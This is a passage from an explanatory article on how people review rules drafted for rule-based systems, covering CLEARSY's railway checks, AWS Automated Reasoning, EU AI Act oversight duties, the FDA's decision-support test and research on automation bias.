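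A rule that is too strict is easier to catch than one that is too lenient, because it rejects good data and an engineer investigates, while a lenient rule produces no warning. Lecomte and Germain acknowledge that "a wrong rule lets errors through" and make people responsible for reviewing the rules. For each of eight kinds of material, their plan lists a reviewer, a reference document and grounds for rejection. The company already required someone other than a rule's designer to check it.

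In one test, the team ran 42 rules on track data with deliberate errors. Seven rules found violations, all of them planted, 28 found none, and seven had nothing to check. The solver reports this last result separately, whereas the hospital alerts that failed silently gave no such signal. The separate report is useful because a track without loops can't test a rule about loops.

The test shows that those seven rules can detect the errors planted for them, but not that all the rules match the specifications. Reviewers and software have caught several plausible mistakes, such as a draft that confused a position on one section of track with a position on the whole line. CLEARSY hasn't yet published how many drafts its reviewers accepted, changed or rejected.

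### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a similar method to companies that want to check a chatbot's answers. A company uploads a document, such as its leave policy, and the service extracts rules and variables from it. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* includes this example of a rule:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
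    eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

Under one example rule, a full-time employee who has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. When an employee asks about leave, several language models translate the question and the chatbot's answer into values for the rule's variables, such as full-time status and months worked. A solver then compares these values with the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that the translation may contain errors, but states that the solver's result is reliable if the translation is correct.

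The solver can prove an answer true, prove it false, or report that it could be either. Suppose a chatbot tells a full-time employee with three months' service that she is eligible. The rule above doesn't apply to her, and it doesn't make other employees *in*eligible, so the solver reports that the answer could be true or false. The simple engines described earlier would have returned "no". The solver can reject the chatbot's answer only if the policy includes another rule, which whoever wrote the leave document may have thought too obvious to write down.

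AWS gives reviewers two reports on the extracted rules. A quality report lists conflicts and unused variables. A fidelity report links each rule to the sentences that support it, and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. AWS recommends sharing the linked sentences with the document's author, who can then check the policy without reading formal logic.

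That makes review easier, but it can hide small errors. The same AWS page gives a sample sentence about employees with "at least 12 months" of service, while the sample rule requires *more* than 12. AWS doesn't present the rule as a translation of that sentence, but a model could easily make this mistake. The rule wouldn't contradict anything, and its link to the sentence would look right. To catch the error, an expert would have to compare the symbol ">" with the words "at least", or test an employee with exactly 12 months.

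Companies can write such tests themselves or have the service generate them from the document (AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025). Users can save tests, rerun them after a change, and suggest corrections in ordinary language. A newer feature diagnoses failed tests and proposes new logic, and a person approves each change before it takes effect (AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*). The reviewer has to check the test as well as the change, because if a generated test has the wrong expected answer, the software may propose changing a correct rule.

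A proof also covers only what the variables describe. In AWS's example, a student says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the solver may find his claim valid. The service will probably list the words about the fake note as untranslated, but someone has to read that list to catch the error.

The service stores numbered, unchangeable versions of a policy and provides the rules behind each proven answer, so a company can find out which rule supported a wrong answer. The company still needs its own record of who approved that rule and what that person had read before approving it.

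### Whether experts can keep up

In the 1980s, knowledge engineers expected to get five to ten rules a day from an expert. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that their program can produce about 25,000 facts in an hour for $10.50, though at the prices they quote, the cost would be closer to $48. If an expert spent one minute on each fact, as Amazon's reviewers did when they had the model's reasons, checking them all would take 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. At four minutes each, it would take about ten months.

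Checking a sample is much faster, but it only estimates the error rate and leaves most of the errors unfound. If 99.2% of the 25,000 facts were right, about 200 would be wrong, and a sample of 250 would contain about two of them. The researchers' more cautious calculation puts the true accuracy at 90.6% or higher, which would allow up to 2,350 errors. That many errors may be acceptable in a reading guide to Plato, but not in a list of drug interactions.

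Asking for fewer rules is more promising. RuleChef's tests and pruning left 22 rules in one version, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon. But on complete court decisions, those rules found 72% of the personal details, compared with 92% for a neural network trained for the task. Someone would have to find the missed details before a court could publish the documents.

The specialists who reviewed the 61 claims kept up easily, since each had ten claims at most. Their longest replies were 19 lines, and each email review took 5 to 17 days. Srinivasan and Menzies didn't record how many minutes the specialists worked, so the study can't show how many claims a person could review carefully in a day.

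### Agreement and rubber-stamping

An expert may approve a wrong rule because it sounds right. Srinivasan and Menzies argue that their specialists weren't rubber-stamping, because they changed, rejected or questioned 14 of the 61 claims. This shows that the specialists read the claims, but nobody knows how many of the other 47 were wrong, so a careful reviewer and a lenient one could have produced the same figures.

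The taxonomy study is more concerning because reviewers who had read the model's reasons agreed with it every time. Hospital experts who rated ChatGPT's suggestions for alerts without knowing their source found few acceptable as written. The results aren't directly comparable, because the hospital study used a much weaker model on a different task, but they suggest that reviewers should record their own answer before they see the model's.

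Researchers could measure rubber-stamping directly by planting errors, as they did to test rule checkers and ontology debuggers. Neither the 61-claim study nor the taxonomy study did this. CLEARSY has already planted errors in its track data, and it could do the same with a few drafted rules, such as by changing 500 to 5 before a second engineer reviews them. The share of planted errors that engineers catch would measure the quality of their review far better than the share of rules they approve.

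## EU and US law: when must people be able to review the rules?

CLEARSY's policy requires someone other than a rule's designer to check each rule. For some systems, the law also addresses human review. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the makers of *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. In the United States, by contrast, software that advises doctors may escape regulation as a medical device if a doctor can review the basis of the advice for herself.

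### Which rule-based systems count as AI

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques that allow this inference, but it excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

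That exclusion probably doesn't cover MYCIN, although people wrote all of its rules and a literal reading could include it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, because these systems draw conclusions about a patient from the encoded knowledge of experts. The guidelines exclude "basic data processing", in which a program follows fixed instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling. Their examples include ordinary spreadsheets and a database query for all customers who bought a certain product last month.

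The Act's definition of AI depends on how a program works, so it may exclude simple programs that do a great deal of harm. If a European hospital used MYCIN today, the Act would probably cover it, because MYCIN's inference engine chains rules together to reach a diagnosis. The Act probably wouldn't cover a benefits office's spreadsheet that divides each claimant's annual income by 26, as Robodebt did, even if it produced many false debts, because a person fixed the formula and the program only does the arithmetic.

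Many systems fall between these two. A hospital alert that looks for patients on amiodarone with no recent thyroid test resembles the customer query, but it also recommends medical care. The guidelines mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the diagnostic systems that count as AI. They also exclude classical heuristics (problem-solving by rules of thumb), such as a chess program that searches through possible moves, yet they list search methods among the techniques of AI. A supplier could cite several of these passages to argue that its system falls outside the Act.

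The Act might cover even a simple benefit calculation if a language model drafted the formula and an official approved it. People would not have "solely" defined the rule, and the office would have used an AI technique to build the system. The guidelines don't discuss this case.

The Commission says that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also declines to list systems that the Act automatically covers or excludes. In July 2026, the EU's legislators added a code for "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" to the categories that independent assessors use when they apply for approval. The legislators evidently expect the Act to cover some of these systems, but the code doesn't show which ones.

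### When a system is high-risk

The Act sets no requirements for most AI systems and concentrates on high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is, or is part of, a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Annex I lists the product laws, including those on medical devices. A medical rule base is high-risk under Annex I if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment.

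Under the Act, the *provider* develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer* uses it. A provider may conclude that a system whose use is listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, but must document its reasons before putting the system on the market.

### Logs, instructions, oversight and explanations

Suppose an EU country used rules like those in Arkansas to set people's hours of home care, and a court found the system to be high-risk AI. The software company would be the provider, and the state agency would be the deployer.

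Article 12 would require the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system is working. A trace would serve this purpose well because it would link each person's answers to the rules that fired and the hours that resulted. But the article doesn't mention rules, and a company might argue that a log of answers and hours is enough. A lawyer could see from such a log that someone with cerebral palsy had lost hours, but not that a programmer had miscoded the condition. Logs can also miss rules that never fire, such as the hospital alerts that failed silently, unless the system records the rules it tried and which of their criteria weren't met.

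Article 13 would also require the company to give the agency clear instructions for use, including the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. To describe the system's limitations, the company would almost certainly have had to mention that it ignored diabetes. But the company might have left out the error about cerebral palsy, which it didn't know about. The article doesn't expressly entitle the agency to a copy of the rules.

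The instructions must also describe any changes that the provider planned at the time of the system's first assessment. The Act calls a change a *substantial modification* if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it alters the system's purpose or affects its compliance. Experts may correct a system of ripple-down rules every day. If such a system were high-risk, its provider would be wise to include the procedure for adding and testing exceptions in the first assessment. Otherwise, a correction that affected compliance could require a new assessment.

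Under Article 14, the system's design must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it in a particular case;
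- stop the system safely.

For the home-care rules, this would mean that a nurse could give someone 56 hours even if the system had calculated 32. Nurses in Arkansas lost that power in 2016. The article lets the nurse override an individual result or stop the system, but it doesn't let her change the rule that produced the 32 hours. It requires two people to confirm a result only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, and even then there are exceptions.

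The person who lost the hours could invoke Article 86, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or rights. The agency would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which would be hard to do without naming the answers that moved the person into a lower group. This explanation would give the person more than claimants in Arkansas received at first, but perhaps no more than the list of changed answers that the agency later sent them.

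Article 86 might force officials to learn how their system works, because an agency that doesn't understand its own rules can't give a meaningful explanation. The article doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient whose doctor relied on a diagnostic device would need to find a right to an explanation in another law.

### The dates now in force

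Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, formally including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12, 13 and 14 for the uses in Annex III, such as public benefits |
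| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation. But the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can use that right before then.

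Systems already in use when the EU AI Act's high-risk duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though those used by public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. Correcting one wrong dose would presumably not count as a significant change, while replacing the whole method of calculation presumably would. When a repair falls somewhere in between, a private hospital with an old rule base might leave a known fault uncorrected for fear of bringing the system under the Act.

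Delayed technical standards were one reason for the postponement. Providers who follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume that they comply with the requirements those standards cover. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The bodies published a standard for quality management in October 2026, but the others for high-risk systems were still in development. Companies therefore still have little official guidance on how detailed a log must be or how to show that oversight is effective.

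### The American test for medical advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency applies that exclusion, which has four conditions:

1. The software doesn't process medical images or signals, as the law firm Cooley summarizes the rule.
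2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to her.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

The software must meet all four conditions. CITI Program, a training provider, lists drug allergy warnings among the functions that typically meet the third, so the rule to withhold amoxicillin from an allergic patient could qualify. If the system also read the X-ray to find the shadow, it would not meet the first.

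The FDA had interpreted the third condition strictly in 2022. It treated as a device any software that gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options, partly because it reasoned that professionals are more likely to over-rely on a single answer. According to the law firm Covington, critics thought this interpretation went beyond what Congress had written and held back useful software.

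The January 2026 guidance replaced the 2022 version. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that such software still fails the third condition. The agency has chosen not to regulate it, and can reverse that choice more easily than Congress can change a statute.

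The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes. The specialists who disagreed about adding a second drug to MYCIN's penicillin might each have said that only one option was appropriate, but chosen different ones. The legal status of software that recommended either treatment would then be uncertain.

Rule-based systems seem better placed to meet the fourth condition because they can display the rules behind a recommendation. But a rule alone doesn't always give people enough information to judge the recommendation. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children but didn't explain why. A developer could help by showing the medical reason and its source next to the rule.

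The condition also concerns what the software is *intended* to allow. It doesn't require evidence that doctors review the basis or find mistakes when they do.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that most people can do what such laws expect of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies. Some banned decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials could depart from a machine's advice, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Such requirements are also common outside the EU. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites Green's work for less specific ones in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa.

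He argues that people often fail to recognize when an algorithm is wrong, and that when they override it, they often make the result worse. A policy that relies on people to correct the algorithm therefore provides little protection, but it makes the algorithm look safe enough to use. An agency can then adopt a system that it would otherwise have had to justify or abandon. If the system harms someone, the agency can blame the official who failed to stop it rather than the people who chose or built it.

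The wording of Article 14 somewhat supports the worry about blame. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A nurse who approved a wrong result might have to show that she had interpreted it correctly, even if she had five minutes per case and no access to the rules.

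The evidence on automation bias goes back to research on cockpits and control rooms. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. In a hospital, the equivalent errors would be forgetting a thyroid test because no alert appeared and accepting an incorrect dose because the system recommended it.

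A newer experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), found a similar effect among specialists. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
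| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could all see the full image, so they had everything they needed to review the advice independently. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group answered incorrectly more than half the time. These were not real clinical decisions, and the radiologists might have taken more care with real patients. Still, the results suggest that showing professionals the basis for a recommendation does not ensure that they will catch its errors.

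Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three studies in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a recommendation from an algorithm than the same one from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but the studies didn't test how well people notice mistakes, and someone who trusts experts and algorithms equally can still accept a wrong answer from either.

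Clinicians also ignore a lot of good advice. In the primary care trial of a language model's alerts, they seldom followed the most serious warnings in full, although experts had judged most of those warnings sound. This is the opposite of over-reliance, but it gives little support to the case for oversight, because a good overseer would accept sound advice and reject only the bad.

### Replies to Green

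Defenders of the AI Act can answer that Article 14 is only one of several safeguards. It particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management and accuracy. Green's criticism applies more strongly to a law that permits a poor system merely because a person approves each result.

Removing the human reviewer could also leave people worse off. When the nurses in Arkansas lost their discretion, disabled people whose care hours made no sense had to go to a hearing or to court. A nurse who makes mistakes may still be better than no nurse, especially for unusual cases that the rules don't cover. Green, who doesn't argue for removing reviewers, wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence the planned oversight works before they adopt it. He thinks the public should then be able to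 examine the proposal and approve or reject it.

That demand seems reasonable and, for rule-based systems, practical. An agency could test its reviewers with planted errors, as CLEARSY could, and also count how many correct results they reverse. If nurses caught only a fifth of the errors, the agency couldn't honestly treat their approval as a safeguard. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test. Its provision on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the problem, which is much weaker than requiring proof that they overcome it.

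### One decision or the rule behind it

Even a very good overseer may correct individual decisions without correcting the rule behind them. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly cuts the hours of 200 people, and 40 nurses review five of these cases each. If they catch 30% of the errors, they restore the hours of 60 people and leave 140 with too little care. The average nurse reverses only one or two of these decisions, which may look to her like odd exceptions, and the unchanged rule will produce the same 200 errors next year.

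The agency could find the fault by logging which rule produced each result and grouping the nurses' overrides by rule, since sixty overrides under one rule would stand out. An expert could then correct the rule and rerun old cases, which would also help the other 140 people. She would need more authority than a nurse who overrides one result, because a bad correction could harm thousands.

The AI Act leaves reviewing the rules mainly to the provider, who must monitor a high-risk system after it goes on the market. The Commission must publish guidance on planning this monitoring, with a voluntary template, by September 2027. In that guidance, the Commission could ask providers to count how often people override each rule and to report what they did about the rules overridden most often.

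The American test is narrower. The statute, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, concerns a decision "regarding an individual patient". If a doctor sees that a recommendation is wrong, she can treat her patient differently, and the software has then met its purpose under the test. The test gives her no right to have the rule changed or to learn how many colleagues have rejected the same advice.
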